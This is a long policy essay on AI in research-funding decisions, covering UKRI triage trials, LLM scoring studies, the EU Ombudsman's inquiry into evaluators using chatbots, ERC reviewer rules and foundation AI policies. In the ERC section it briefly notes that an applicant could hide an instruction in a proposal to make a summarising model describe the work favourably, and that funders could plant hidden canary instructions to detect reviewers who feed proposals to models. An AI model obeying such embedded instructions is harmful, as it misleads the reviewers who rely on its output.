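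Two of the changes relate to what CRANE did. UKRI will test letting its own staff reject weak applications without sending them to reviewers. It will also explore AI-assisted assessment. In the first trial, the UK Metascience Unit, which runs experiments on how to fund research, will compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made.

Under this plan, people reject live applications, while AI judges old ones whose results cannot change. CRANE had already let AI reject live applications, which the national funder was not ready to do.

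A retrospective trial is a sensible first step because the old applications include those that reviewers turned down. UKRI can therefore see which proposals AI would have rejected but people funded, and vice versa. The trial cannot show how applicants would write if they knew that a model would read their proposals first, or whether staff would challenge the model's recommendations under deadline.

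UKRI's principles for the reforms include keeping human judgement central to "funding decisions". Chapman went further and promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision". Under UKRI's wording, a funder might claim that the panel makes the funding decisions and triage only prepares for them. CRANE's assurances relied on this distinction. Chapman's wording makes it harder to exempt triage, since a rejection at that stage is plainly a decision.

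Advice to UKRI from the previous year has the same weakness. The Innovation and Research Caucus' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025) recommends AI for administrative stages such as pre-screening and classifying applications, but not for peer review or final funding decisions. Triage happens early, like pre-screening, but it is final for the applicants it removes. Rules based on the stage of the process will keep having this problem. It would be safer to base them on what the model's output can do, and to require a person to read any application that the output could eliminate.

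UKRI's list also includes ways to reduce the reviewing load without AI. One is demand management, which usually means limiting how many applications each university can submit. According to an evaluation for UKRI that Salmon cites, this approach risks moving work to the universities, whose internal selection may be more biased or less competent than the funder's. The funder would never see a false rejection made inside a university.

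Another option is distributed peer review, in which applicants to a call review one another's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. UKRI plans to use it more often for calls that attract many applicants. Because applicants would be judging their competitors, the method needs some protection against tactical marking. It would still have suited CRANE, which drew its reviewers from its own membership and already allowed them to apply.

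### Two tests on British proposals

The case for AI triage depends on how well models can tell strong proposals from weak ones. UKRI funded research on this before CRANE's call. The Metascience Unit gave £106,078 to a team to test language models in four roles, including triaging weak proposals, according to the Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*. Team members published *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* in September 2026.

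The researchers used 2,267 proposals from four open calls in 2023, two run by EPSRC and two by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). UKRI supplied the original reviewers' scores, on a scale of 1 to 6, and the scores panel members gave the shortlisted proposals before their meetings. The researchers had to work in a secure environment with no internet, so they tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline.

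The researchers gave the models UKRI's assessment criteria as instructions. They had four of the models score each proposal ten times and the two slower ones five times, varying the wording each time, and averaged each model's scores. Google's Gemma 3 27B did best. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Given two proposals from the same call, Gemma would pick the same one as the reviewers between 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

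The human reviewers' scores correlated with each other at only 0.24 on average, while Gemma's correlated with individual reviewers' at 0.19. By this measure, the model was somewhat worse than an additional reviewer would have been. Panel members' scores correlated with each other much more strongly, at 0.38, but Gemma's correlated with individual panel members' at only 0.14.

The test probably understates what the model could do, because the model received only the sections on the project's vision and approach, while the reviewers also had information about the team, the budget and ethics. But an earlier test suggests that more text does not always help. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, which used Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994, the same model reached its best correlation, 0.33, when it received only titles and summaries. That was little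 more than half the correlation between the human reviewers.

All six models also gave higher scores than human reviewers did, and most scored within a narrow range. Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of around 0.3 points, compared with 0.8 for the reviewers. The researchers therefore treated the scores as useful only for ranking. A ranking does not show which proposals are good enough to fund, so somebody has to choose how many to reject. Rejecting half reflects the funder's capacity more than the quality of the rejected proposals.

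The second test examined which flaws models detect in a proposal. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) took six computer science proposals written for EPSRC and devised 42 ways to make an application worse, such as inflating the budget, removing a key member of the team or making the timetable unrealistically short. They then asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to review the altered versions.

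The reviews caught 21% of the flaws. The model did best when it reviewed each application section by section, catching about 29%, compared with about 17% when it read everything at once. Having it play five different reviewers and then combine their opinions did no better and cost far more to run.

The model caught about 41% of mismatches between a proposal and the aims of the call, but the researchers had created those by altering the call document, and the model may have detected them because its training covered what such documents normally contain. It clearly identified only about 8% of the flaws in the team's competence and caught about 6% of the flaws in clarity. It never flagged an acronym whose explanation had been removed. Language models are good at inferring what an unclear passage means, which makes them poor at detecting that a reader might not understand it.

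The model also gave different scores when it reviewed the same text repeatedly. When it reviewed the whole application at once, differences between versions of the text accounted for only 14% of the variation in its scores, and the rest was noise. When it reviewed one section at a time, those differences accounted for 50%, but the scores were about 1.2 points lower on the six-point scale. With a fixed pass mark, the apparently technical choice between the two methods could therefore decide whether an applicant went through.

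The experiment was small, with proposals from one university and one family of models. The 21% shows that a favourable review from this model was poor evidence that a proposal was sound. It does not show that people do better, because Thorne and colleagues did not measure how many of the planted flaws human reviewers would have caught. The noise in the scores is the more serious problem for triage, because an applicant near the cut-off could pass on one run and fail on the next.

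### What a weak score does to the best proposals

To illustrate a correlation of 0.26, suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and rejects the 500 with the lowest model scores. Assume that the model's scores and the experts' average scores together follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with that correlation.

The experts would place 100 proposals in their top tenth, with scores averaging about 1.75 standard deviations above the experts' mean. The model's scores correlate only weakly with the experts' (0.26), so these proposals average only 0.26 × 1.75, or about 0.46, standard deviations above the model's mean. Individual proposals vary around that average by nearly a full standard deviation, so about 32 of the 100 would fall in the model's lower half, and the funder would reject them.

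The same calculation works for other correlations and for a smaller cut.

| Correlation with experts' average score | Top-tenth proposals lost if the funder rejects the lower half | Lost if it rejects the lowest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure chance) | 50% | 20% |
| 0.26 (Gemma 3 27B) | 32% | 9% |
| 0.34 (one human reviewer) | 26% | 6% |
| 0.50 | 16% | 3% |

The figure for a human reviewer is an estimate. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, one reviewer's scores will correlate at about 0.34 with the average of three others, because averaging cancels some individual quirks. A funder that gave each proposal to a single expert and rejected the lower half would lose about a quarter of the best proposals too, so replacing the model with one hurried person would not have solved CRANE's problem. Rejecting a fifth of the proposals instead of half would matter more, reducing the loss from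 32% to 9%.

These numbers illustrate the effect a weak score can have and are not an estimate of how CRANE's tool performed. The tool may have been much better than Gemma, or worse. The numbers are also based on the assumption that the experts' average is correct, which gives the experts too much credit given how often they disagree.

Far stronger models than those in either test existed by late 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's most difficult simulated network for testing hacking skills. Such models would probably catch many of the flaws that GPT-OSS-20B missed, and they might predict reviewers' scores much better. If reviewers correlate at 0.24, a model that perfectly predicted their shared view of each proposal would correlate at about 0.70 with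 the average of three of them, well above 0.26. But a funder that must keep proposals offline, as UKRI required in its own test, may be unable to use the strongest models.

One argument for AI triage does not depend on high accuracy. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* suggests that funders might accept a model's decision without human review for small grants, where expert review costs too much relative to the award. CRANE's grants, at £10,000 to £50,000, fit this description. But its proposals were also short, at most 4,000 words. An expert can read that in about 20 minutes, so a quick human check of each rejection would have cost little compared with a £50,000 award.

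The same researchers point out that UKRI designs the assessment process but largely leaves the outcome to academic reviewers and panels. If a model replaces the reviewers, the funder takes on their share of the responsibility and has to watch for bias and unintended effects. CRANE shifted responsibility in this way for half of its applicants, while its public assurances still described the duties of reviewers and a panel.

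CRANE has the tool's original decisions and has promised a fresh review of every application. If the new reviewers do not know which proposals the tool rejected, CRANE could count how many of those they judge fundable and publish the number without identifying anyone. Triage normally leaves no such evidence, because rejected proposals get no further review.

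## European Union grants: evaluators who use AI on their own

The "la Caixa" Foundation and CRANE each decided to use a model, so each could have told applicants what it did. A model can also influence a funding decision without the funder choosing to use one. Funders send many proposals to outside experts, who often work alone and on their own computers. An expert who is short of time can paste a proposal into a chatbot, ask for the proposal's weaknesses and submit the answer as a review, which looks to the funder like an ordinary expert opinion.

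On 30 October 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the European Commission to keep better records of AI use by the experts who evaluate projects for EU funds. Her inquiry began with a complaint from a company whose evaluators had used AI.

### The Polish company's complaint

The company, based in Poland, applied to the EIC Accelerator, an EU programme for innovative start-ups and small firms, in a round that closed on 8 November 2023. The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA), which runs the programme, had outside experts evaluate the proposal and did not fund it. The company was concerned that the experts had used commercial AI systems to prepare their reviews. EISMEA looked into this and found that some had used AI to edit their reviews and research background information.

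According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)*, the letter that opened the inquiry, the company argued that the use of AI might have made the evaluation unfair. It sought compensation because experts might have disclosed its business secrets by uploading parts of the proposal. It also asked for clearer rules on evaluators' use of AI and on telling applicants about it.

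Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, pursued only the request for clearer rules. She found that EISMEA had explained the evaluation clearly and reasonably, and saw insufficient grounds to investigate the scoring, the alleged disclosure or the claim for damages. EISMEA had told the company that it could resubmit an improved proposal, and that such proposals should generally not contain confidential information unless the applicant clearly marked it as restricted. Leaving such information out is difficult for a start-up, which can hardly win money for an invention without describing it, and marking a page as restricted would not physically stop an expert from pasting it into a chatbot.

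EISMEA's finding about the experts may also be incomplete. Anjinho asked to see EISMEA's exchanges with the experts about AI, so the experts' own accounts were probably much of the evidence. An expert who had asked a chatbot to judge the proposal would have had good reason to mention only the editing. Even background research can disclose a secret if the expert describes the company's product in the query.

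The experts chose the tools, and what they typed determined what the tools did. EISMEA had to answer for the refusal, but it learned of the AI use only when it investigated the company's concern. The company could complain to the agency and then to the Ombudsman, which is more recourse than CRANE's call document or the "la Caixa" rules offered. The agency accepted that evaluators had used AI, but the company got neither a new evaluation nor compensation.

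According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning AI use in evaluation of EU funding proposals* (2026), the company complained on 14 October 2025, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 4 February 2026 into whether the institutions had sufficient safeguards. Ombudswoman Anjinho included the Commission because it had adopted some of the rules that apply to evaluators.

She asked the two bodies what they had told experts about AI, whether they had assessed the risks, and whether they would address AI explicitly in experts' contracts. She also asked whether experts had to disclose their use, for example in a questionnaire, and whether EISMEA ever checked without a complaint. Applicants rarely see any sign of AI use, so an agency that waits for complaints will seldom investigate.

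Anjinho asked the Commission to "further strengthen accountability and transparency" in experts' use of AI (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation*, 2026). She cannot force the Commission to comply. Her request came almost three years after the company applied, and it concerns future evaluations.

If each expert had declared any AI use when submitting the review, EISMEA would have known about it before refusing the company and could have asked questions or found another reviewer. Instead, it had to work out afterwards what had happened. An expert could still lie in a declaration, but a false statement is much easier to penalise than silence.

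The European Commission also publishes general advice, the *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*. The fourth edition (October 2026) treats confidentiality as non-negotiable and disclosure as necessary for trust. The guidelines are not binding, and any specific legal or policy requirement takes precedence over them. They also place accountability with the people who use AI and their institutions. For an evaluator, that institution may be a university with no part in the funding decision, so a funder still needs its own contract to settle the evaluator's obligations to it.

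In a separate inquiry, the European Ombudsman accepted that AI can support decisions but held that institutions should not delegate decisions to it. She proposed training the civil servants who oversee AI and encouraging them to depart from its suggestions where appropriate. Those measures suit staff who use a system their employer knows about, but they do little about an expert who uses a private chatbot account, because nobody oversees that use.

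### What the European Research Council allows

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds researcher-led science for the EU, published detailed rules for its own reviewers on 23 March 2026, while the Ombudsman's inquiry was under way. The rules, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, apply to ERC panel members and remote reviewers, not to EISMEA's experts.

The rules rest on two principles. Non-delegation bars reviewers from leaving the understanding or evaluation of a proposal to an AI system, and privacy and confidentiality bars them from sending any part of a proposal to an external AI system. Any use of AI must satisfy both, so a reviewer who runs a model offline avoids the confidentiality problem but still may not ask the model for a judgement.

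| What the reviewer asks AI to do | With a public online tool | With a secure or local tool |
|---|---|---|
| Find information on the proposal's topic | Allowed, without entering proposal text | Allowed |
| Polish or translate a written review | Allowed if the text contains no personal data or proposal content | Allowed if the tool adds no arguments |
| Expand the reviewer's bullet points into paragraphs | Forbidden | Allowed if the tool adds no judgements |
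| Summarise the proposal in place of reading it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Assess the methods or novelty | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Draft a review for the reviewer to edit | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Check a review for missing points | Forbidden | Forbidden |

UKRI draws a similar line between polishing a review and evaluating a proposal, but the ERC's examples show more clearly where it is hard to follow. A useful review discusses the proposal in detail, so a reviewer who pastes one into a public chatbot to improve the grammar will usually disclose something from the proposal. Reviewers can therefore safely polish only general remarks this way and need a secure tool for the rest. EISMEA found that experts had used AI to "edit" their reviews, which leaves open whether they disclosed anything.

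Expanding bullet points is harder still. If a reviewer writes "risk plan weak" and asks a local model to turn it into a paragraph without supplying reasons, the model will probably invent them. The European Research Council accepts the expanded text only if it reflects the reviewer's original ideas, and would prefer that reviewers leave their notes unexpanded. That is good advice, because applicants learn more from a few blunt notes than from a fluent page the reviewer never thought through.

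A reviewer may upload a whole proposal to a university's AI system, provided that contracts prevent the provider from storing it or training on it and keep out unauthorised users. But reviewers still may not delegate their evaluation to AI, so the upload has few permitted uses. Checking whether the bibliography is up to date is a borderline case. The ERC forbids reviewers from doing this with external tools to protect confidentiality. A secure system would resolve that concern, but judging the references outdated comes close to assessing the proposal's merit.

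### Why a private summary is still forbidden

The ERC forbids reviewers from summarising proposals with AI, even on their own computers where no outsider sees the proposal, because it regards understanding the whole proposal as a core part of the reviewer's job. A reviewer who reads only a summary is not evaluating the work as the applicant described it.

Summarising also involves judgement, because a model has to select what matters when it reduces forty pages to one. A reviewer who sees only that page cannot tell what is missing, and may criticise the applicant for not planning a control experiment that the summary left out. Errors can also favour the applicant. The model that Thorne and colleagues tested rarely noticed unclear writing, and such a model could turn a muddled proposal into a clear summary. An applicant could also hide an instruction in the proposal telling the model to describe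 the work favourably.

The ERC is less clear about reviewers who have already read the proposals. A reviewer with thirty to discuss might want AI to write short reminders before the panel meets. The ERC's example concerns a summary made "to avoid reading it in full", which this reviewer is not doing, but its general rule against having AI understand a proposal appears to cover reminders too. A reviewer would be wise to assume that it does, although the ERC's reasons for the rule support it less well in this case.

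Non-delegation has another benefit, which the guidelines do not mention. Funders ask several people to review a proposal so that their individual mistakes partly cancel out, but this works less well if the reviewers all consult the same model.

If reviewers agree as little as UKRI's did (a correlation of 0.24) and the rest of each score is individual error, the average of three scores correlates with their shared view at about 0.70. If the total error stayed the same but half of it came from a model that all three reviewers consulted, averaging could not cancel that half, and the correlation would fall to about 0.57. The reviewers' scores would, however, correlate with one another at 0.62 instead of 0.24, so the panel would probably feel more confident in a less accurate result.

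A good model might reduce the reviewers' errors enough to make up for this. To find out, a funder would need to know which reviewers used which model.

### What a funder can prove

A reviewer's private AI summary is almost undetectable. The reviewer can read it and then write the review by hand, leaving no trace in the funder's files. An online chatbot may keep a history, but only in the reviewer's account, which the funder ordinarily cannot access. The funder can ask the reviewer, as EISMEA appears to have done, but it has little evidence to check the answer against.

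Software that detects AI-written text is of limited help because the ERC permits some AI-assisted writing. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reviews, AI drafted 100 in breach of the rules, reviewers wrote 300 themselves and used AI only for permitted polishing, and they wrote 600 without AI. A detector that flags 90% of the AI-assisted reviews and 5% of the others would flag 390. Only 90 of those, or 23%, would break the rules. The detector would also miss anyone who used AI to understand the proposal and then wrote the review unaided.

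A funder could hide an instruction in the copies of proposals it sends to reviewers, such as a request to include an unusual phrase. Finding the phrase in a review would be strong evidence that the reviewer had given the document to a model. But the model might not follow the instruction or might reveal it to the reviewer, and experts, who often work for little money, may resent the deception.

Checking whether reviewers read the proposals may be more productive. If reviewers had to open proposals on the funder's platform, the platform could record that someone had a forty-page document open for three minutes. Panel members can also question one another about details. Both checks address the duty that the ERC's rule is meant to protect, though neither proves that anyone used AI. Remote reviewers who only send in written reports are harder to question, so a funder might telephone a random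 sample of them.

A funder can also estimate how common forbidden use is without identifying anyone, using a survey method called randomised response. Each reviewer privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" regardless, and those who get tails say honestly whether they broke the rule, so no single "yes" is incriminating. If 60% of 1,000 reviewers answer "yes", the coin accounts for about 50 percentage points. The other 10 points come from the half who answered honestly, so about 20% of reviewers broke the rule, give or take 6 points. The method depends on reviewers trusting it, but it would show how common the problem is better than a handful of complaints would.

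### What a refused applicant could show

An applicant has less evidence than the funder, usually just the written comments and the result. Stock phrases and an oddly smooth style are weak evidence of improper AI use, since the reviewer may have used AI for translation, which is permitted. Applicants will usually do better to complain about a factual error, which they can prove without knowing whether a person or a model made it. For example, a review might criticise the lack of an equipment budget when the budget is on page 20.

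An applicant who proves that evaluators used AI must still show that it affected the result. In the Polish company's case, the agency itself found that evaluators had used AI, but this did not show how they would have scored the proposal without it. A fresh review could not settle the question either, because reviewers disagree so much that a higher second score might only reflect a different reviewer.

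Funders could solve this by treating a breach of the non-delegation rule like an undisclosed conflict of interest. When a reviewer turns out to be the applicant's business rival, a funder can discard the review without proof that the rivalry changed the score. It could likewise replace any review that an expert had delegated to a model. The applicant would still have to show that the breach occurred, so a declaration at the time of review is valuable.

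### A ban or disclosed use

The best argument for a ban is that applicants have been promised an expert's judgement, and telling them that a model drafted the review does not provide it. A ban also gives reviewers a simple answer when deadlines are close, and it protects unpublished ideas from being copied into systems the funder does not control. Weak enforcement is not a decisive objection, because many reviewers take the work seriously and will follow a clear rule.

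The case for allowing disclosed use starts with the pressure on these reviewers. Science Europe's *Research evaluation in the era of AI* summarises a report that the association published with the ERC in December 2026. The report followed a workshop in Brussels that September, attended by senior representatives of more than 40 research organisations from several continents. Twenty organisations said they were using or exploring ways to manage demand, including caps on applications, limits on resubmission and early screening. They described the growth in applications as a shared problem that threatens the sustainability of peer review.

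Under that pressure some experts will use AI whatever the rules, and a ban gives them a reason to hide it. Reviewers who obey the ban spend more hours on each proposal, while those who ignore it face little risk. A ban also deprives funders of evidence. The Science Europe summary lists joint experiments and common standards for AI in evaluation as areas for cooperation. Funders could randomly assign some reviewers an approved tool and compare their work with other reviewers' work, but the comparison would be unreliable if reviewers in both groups were secretly using chatbots.

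The workshop's participants also discussed AI-assisted screening, which some organisations are exploring. The ERC's guidelines, like UKRI's policy, restrict reviewers but leave open what a funder itself may do with AI. If reviewers may not delegate assessment to AI because applicants deserve a human assessment, that reason applies at least as strongly to the funder.

Reviewers will not admit to using AI if every admission leads to an appeal or loses them future work. To get honest answers, a funder would need to ask every reviewer the same specific questions, say which uses are acceptable, and protect reviewers who report those uses.

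The ERC's ban on delegating judgement is worth keeping, but it would work better alongside a secure tool that the funder provides for permitted tasks such as translation. The tool could log its use automatically, so the decision record would depend less on reviewers' memory and honesty. Some reviewers would still use private chatbots, but they would have less reason to. Applicants could also hold the funder accountable for its choice of tool.

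## Foundations: what boards decide and what staff may give to a model

The Polish company could complain to the European Ombudsman because EISMEA is a public agency. An applicant refused by a private foundation seldom has a comparable body to complain to. The foundation's own board members have the clearest legal duty to question its methods, and they can do that only if they know how staff are using models.

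Many boards probably don't know how their staff use AI. Civil Society's *Charity sector risks public trust as AI use outpaces governance, report warns* (2026) reported that, among hundreds of UK charities, 76% used AI, up from 61% a year earlier. Most of this use was informal and without trustee oversight. In the United States, a Technology Association of Grantmakers survey, reported by The Chronicle of Philanthropy in March 2025, found that 81% of foundations were experimenting with AI, but only 30% had an AI policy and 9% an advisory group.

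### Who is legally responsible

The board of a charity in England and Wales consists of trustees, nearly all unpaid. They control the charity and are legally responsible for its management, according to *The essential trustee*, guidance from the regulator, the Charity Commission. Trustees can delegate decisions to staff, a committee or one of their own number. But they "remain responsible and accountable for all decisions", including those made at meetings they missed, according to the Commission's *Decision-making for charity trustees*.

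The regulator tells boards to give delegates terms of reference and clear reporting lines, and says boards should not usually delegate high-risk or novel decisions. A board might reasonably let its director approve any grant under £50,000. But letting a model screen applications for the first time is novel and affects every applicant, so the board should probably make that decision itself, however small the grants.

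Trustees must also follow seven principles that the courts have developed, including informing themselves sufficiently, considering all relevant factors and disregarding irrelevant ones. A model makes this last duty harder to meet, because a board can't disregard a factor it doesn't know about. If the model has learned to mark down awkward English, for example, that irrelevant factor has affected the refusals even though no trustee or officer intended it.

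Trustees who consider and act on appropriate professional advice are likely to have some protection if a decision goes wrong, but a model's recommendation may not count as such advice. The Charity Commission warned in *Charities and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that trustees may breach their duties if they make a critical decision solely on AI-generated advice, without reasonable independent checks. It expects humans to oversee the use of AI to prevent material errors. It did not plan to issue specific guidance on AI and preferred trustees to apply the existing guidance.

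If someone raises a serious concern, the Commission looks mainly at how the trustees reached their decision. It can open a statutory inquiry, and trustees may have to repay a loss jointly. The Commission is therefore a forum in Bovens's sense, but it supervises how trustees run charities and does not reconsider individual refusals. An applicant who believes that a model misread one proposal would get little help from it without evidence of wider mismanagement.

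In the United States, directors' duties come mainly from state law. The Model Nonprofit Corporation Act, a template for state legislation, requires directors to act in good faith and with reasonable care. It lets them rely on reports from staff and outside experts whom they reasonably believe to be competent. Because this provision refers to people, a director who accepts a model's ranking is probably relying, in legal terms, on the employee who presents it. The director therefore needs some reason to think the employee understands the ranking. State attorneys general usually enforce these duties, and applicants who are refused funding can rarely do so themselves.

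### How Stanford Impact Labs tested AI agents

Stanford Impact Labs, a Stanford University programme that funds research on social problems, built a system of AI agents to analyse and rank its applications. The programme receives more than 70 letters of interest a year across two funding stages. Generalist reviewers, who include academics, practitioners and staff, narrow these to about 15, which subject experts then examine. The programme's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* explains that the generalists have little time for each letter, often work outside their own field and interpret the scoring guide differently.

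Some agents reviewed the research literature and surveyed related work, while others assessed the letter as an academic or a practitioner might. These analyses did not help much in choosing between letters, so the developers added a tournament. A final agent received two letters at a time with all the background analyses, chose the stronger and explained why. It judged more than a thousand pairs.

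The lab ranked the letters from the results using the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. A letter gains points for a win and loses points for a loss, and an unexpected result moves more points. Under the standard formula, a letter rated 200 points above its opponent has a chance of winning of 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 76%. It gains about 24% of the points at stake if it wins and loses about 76% if it is beaten.

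If 70 letters competed in one pool, a thousand matches would give each letter about 29. This would average out much of the random error, but not any bias in the agent that judged every match. If the agent rated randomised trials higher than interviews, that bias would affect a project based on interviews in every match. An Elo rating also measures a letter only against its rivals, so it cannot show whether the top 15 are good enough to fund.

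The system ranked the whole pool and wrote its reports in two days for about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. The lab calls this a tenfold saving, though its figures imply a fifteenfold one. The lab has promised to keep human review of all proposals, so it can achieve most of that saving only by having fewer people read each letter.

To test quality, the lab reviewed more than 200 applications from a four-year period and compared the generalists' rankings and the AI's rankings with its eventual funding decisions. Both sets of rankings matched those decisions about equally well. The test favored the generalists, though, because a letter normally had to get past them to win funding. When the generalists had turned down a good project, ranking it highly counted against the AI.

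For the same reason, the test cannot show whether the AI's different choices were better. The lab suggests that the AI may have detected something its reviewers missed, but nobody funded those projects to find out. The comparison also uses a small number of awards, because at 15 a year only about 60 letters would have reached the experts. If the agents can search the literature, they may also find publications from the winning projects, which would weaken a test on old applications.

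In the 2025–26 round, the lab first ran its normal process, then showed the AI reports to key decision-makers before they settled the shortlist. The reports matched many of the human assessments, included points the reviewers had not raised, and influenced some borderline decisions. Staff later used them to find suitable experts and prepare interview questions. Showing the reports late was a sensible precaution against automation bias, because people had already formed their own views. The process was not a controlled comparison of reviewers with and without AI advice, which the social innovation platform MIT Solve has tried.

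The lab assessed the risks before the test. Its post lists the safeguards that followed but does not include the assessment. The lab told applicants about the AI and let them opt out, protected their data, kept people accountable for decisions and set out what it wanted to learn. An opt-out is useful only if applicants are not harmed by using it. Those who opt out are still fully considered for funding through human review, but a decision-maker may have a detailed report on every letter except theirs.

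Stanford Impact Labs also found that AI could change some shortlisting decisions and might affect certain fields or methods more than others. It could not yet tell whether this was bias or better judgement, and outsiders cannot easily check. An August 2026 version of its post repeats the plan to share the system publicly but omits the earlier invitation to sign up for the code and the full evaluation.

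On the five questions, the lab chose and built the tool, and its developers decided what the agents looked for. People read every letter, and the lab's decision-makers approved the shortlist. The account doesn't name anyone who signed the refusals. It also doesn't describe any way for applicants to see or contest an AI report, so a mistaken literature review could count against a project without the researcher knowing.

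### MacArthur's rule and what it leaves open

The MacArthur Foundation, a large private foundation in Chicago, has promised to keep AI out of such decisions. Mack and Sears, a vice president and a programme director there, write that it will "never use AI to make a grant", hire an employee or write a strategy. One reason they give is that AI lacks integrity and can produce false and misleading information. The foundation's formal policy, which a committee of its board last approved on 23 September 2026, also forbids staff to use AI for "grantmaking decisions or evaluation".

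Such a rule is easy for staff to remember and prevents them from blaming a model for an award. Read literally, however, it doesn't cover refusing an application, and a foundation turns down far more applicants than it funds. The formal policy is worded more broadly and should cover refusals. Its reference to "evaluation" is ambiguous, because foundations use that word both for assessing applications and for measuring what a grant achieved.

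The rule is also unclear about work that comes before a decision. MacArthur lets staff use approved tools to draft summaries and find patterns in data. Mack and Sears rule out AI for writing a strategy but list it as an input to strategy development. If the foundation applied the same distinction to grants, an officer could let a model summarise an application and then decide personally. An officer who read only the summary would be doing what the European Research Council forbids its reviewers to do.

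Sorting can have a larger effect. Suppose a model ranks 300 applications by how well they fit a programme, and officers read from the top until they have found 20 worth funding. The model has made no grant, but applicants near the bottom have lost because the officers never read their applications. Almeida (2026), in *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, distinguishes AI that informs a decision from AI that determines it. Here the ranking informs decisions about the applications officers read and determines the outcome for the rest.

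MacArthur's rules on data may restrict the use of AI in grantmaking more than its ban on AI decisions does. Staff may put public information into most tools, and anonymised grantee data into approved tools with an enterprise licence. They need the general counsel's approval before entering sensitive material, which includes applicants' personal details, financial information and intellectual property. Most full applications contain some of these, so the general counsel's decisions about confidentiality may also determine how far the foundation uses AI in grantmaking.

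The staff committee that approves AI tools can advise on grantmaking but has no authority over it. This keeps technologists from choosing grantees, but it also means the people who know the tools best do not supervise their use in selection. MacArthur could remove most of the doubt by stating whether staff may use AI to summarise, score or rank applications.

The Jerome Foundation, which supports individual artists, has done much of this. In its *Guidance on AI Use*, updated on 30 November 2026, the foundation promises that staff will not enter applicants' personal information, written answers or work samples into AI tools or use AI to summarise applications. It gives its panellists a similar instruction. The one exception is transcribing answers that artists give on video. A panellist who reads only the transcript could still hold the software's errors against an artist with a strong accent.

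Other organisations encourage what Jerome forbids. Fast Forward's *AI Proposal Assessment Tool* offers prompts for reviewers who upload or paste a proposal into an assistant such as ChatGPT. Fast Forward designed the prompts to avoid summaries and funding recommendations, and tells reviewers to read the proposal themselves. But it asks them to remove personal information only if their organisation's policies require it, so applicants to a foundation without such a policy get little protection.

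### Safeguards that funders require or recommend

TAG and Project Evident, a US nonprofit that helps organisations use data, released the best-known framework for foundations in December 2023, with input from nearly 300 practitioners and other contributors. Two of its presenters, Sarah Di Troia and Jean Westrick, explain it in Community IT's *Ethics, AI Tools, and Policies. How is Your Philanthropy Using AI?*. They say foundations should tell people when AI is in use, let them opt out, have staff check the AI's accuracy and offer a manual review on request. Di Troia advises against trying to ban AI, which she compares to ordering the tide not to rise. The Connecticut Council for Philanthropy's *Responsible AI Adoption in Philanthropy* (2023) describes the framework as "a catalogue of considerations", so foundations can choose which parts to follow.

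Trustees at the Wenner-Gren Foundation (2025), which funds anthropology, helped draft its AI policy. If a board approves only a general policy, staff still have to decide how it applies to a particular funding round. A board would have more control if it approved specific uses, for example letting a model extract budget figures but not rank applicants.

Someone also has to oversee the tool between board meetings. Westrick (2024), in *An AI Roadmap for Philanthropy in 2025*, recommends that foundations set up advisory committees and share ownership of AI across departments. This brings in more expertise but risks Thompson's problem of many hands unless one named person can suspend the tool. The Wenner-Gren Foundation requires staff to get a supervisor's written permission for routine uses of generative AI, so there is at least a record of who allowed each use.

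#### Criteria before scores

A funder should settle its criteria before running a model. The Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship's guidebook for companies describes AI as an aid to human judgement, but includes a sample prompt for having a model score proposals on seven dimensions and recommend whether to fund, fund with conditions or decline. The prompt refers to "our stated giving priorities" without listing them and sets no weights. The model's total therefore counts all seven dimensions equally, although nobody at the funder has decided that they matter equally.

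The center tried this on three real applications. The model gave them 60, 54 and 34 points out of 70 and recommended declining the last. Two of the three comments under that recommendation repeat its advice on the 54-point application word for word. One of these suggests partial funding for a pilot year, which makes no sense as a reason to decline, but a hurried officer could easily copy it into a rejection letter.

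Grant Guardian, a free tool from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, reads a charity's tax return or audited accounts and produces a financial scorecard based on measures the user chooses, such as losses in consecutive years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Foundations Are Using AI to Vet Grantees* (2025) reported that 189 grantmakers had adopted the tool. Choosing the measures still takes thought, because a flag for consecutive losses would also catch a charity that is deliberately spending down large reserves.

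#### Testing, disclosure and appeal

SMU DataArts' *AI and the Future of Grantmaking* (2026) suggests two tests that need no technical training. A funder can run old applications whose results it knows through the model, or submit invented ones that differ in only one feature, such as the organisation's size or age. If the model scores the older organisation higher in otherwise identical applications, age has influenced the score.

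One pair proves little because scores vary between runs. If repeated scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Averaging over 50 independent pairs reduces this to 0.1, so a consistent penalty of 0.3 points would usually show. Invented applications are better than old ones for finding this kind of bias because the decisions on old applications may share it.

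Funders disagree about whether to tell applicants and grantees that they use AI. The GitLab Foundation tells applicants in its handbook that it uses Grant Guardian, and a poor scorecard may lead staff to ask the applicant for an explanation. The United Way of Greater Philadelphia and Southern New Jersey adopted the tool to review the finances of 100 existing grantees before renewing their grants. As of mid-2025 it had not published a policy telling grantees about it, though it planned to. NationSwell, reporting on a discussion among funders, treats disclosure as dependent on context and on how much the funder uses AI. That gives the funder too much discretion when a tool can contribute to a refusal, because applicants cannot correct a scorecard they don't know about.

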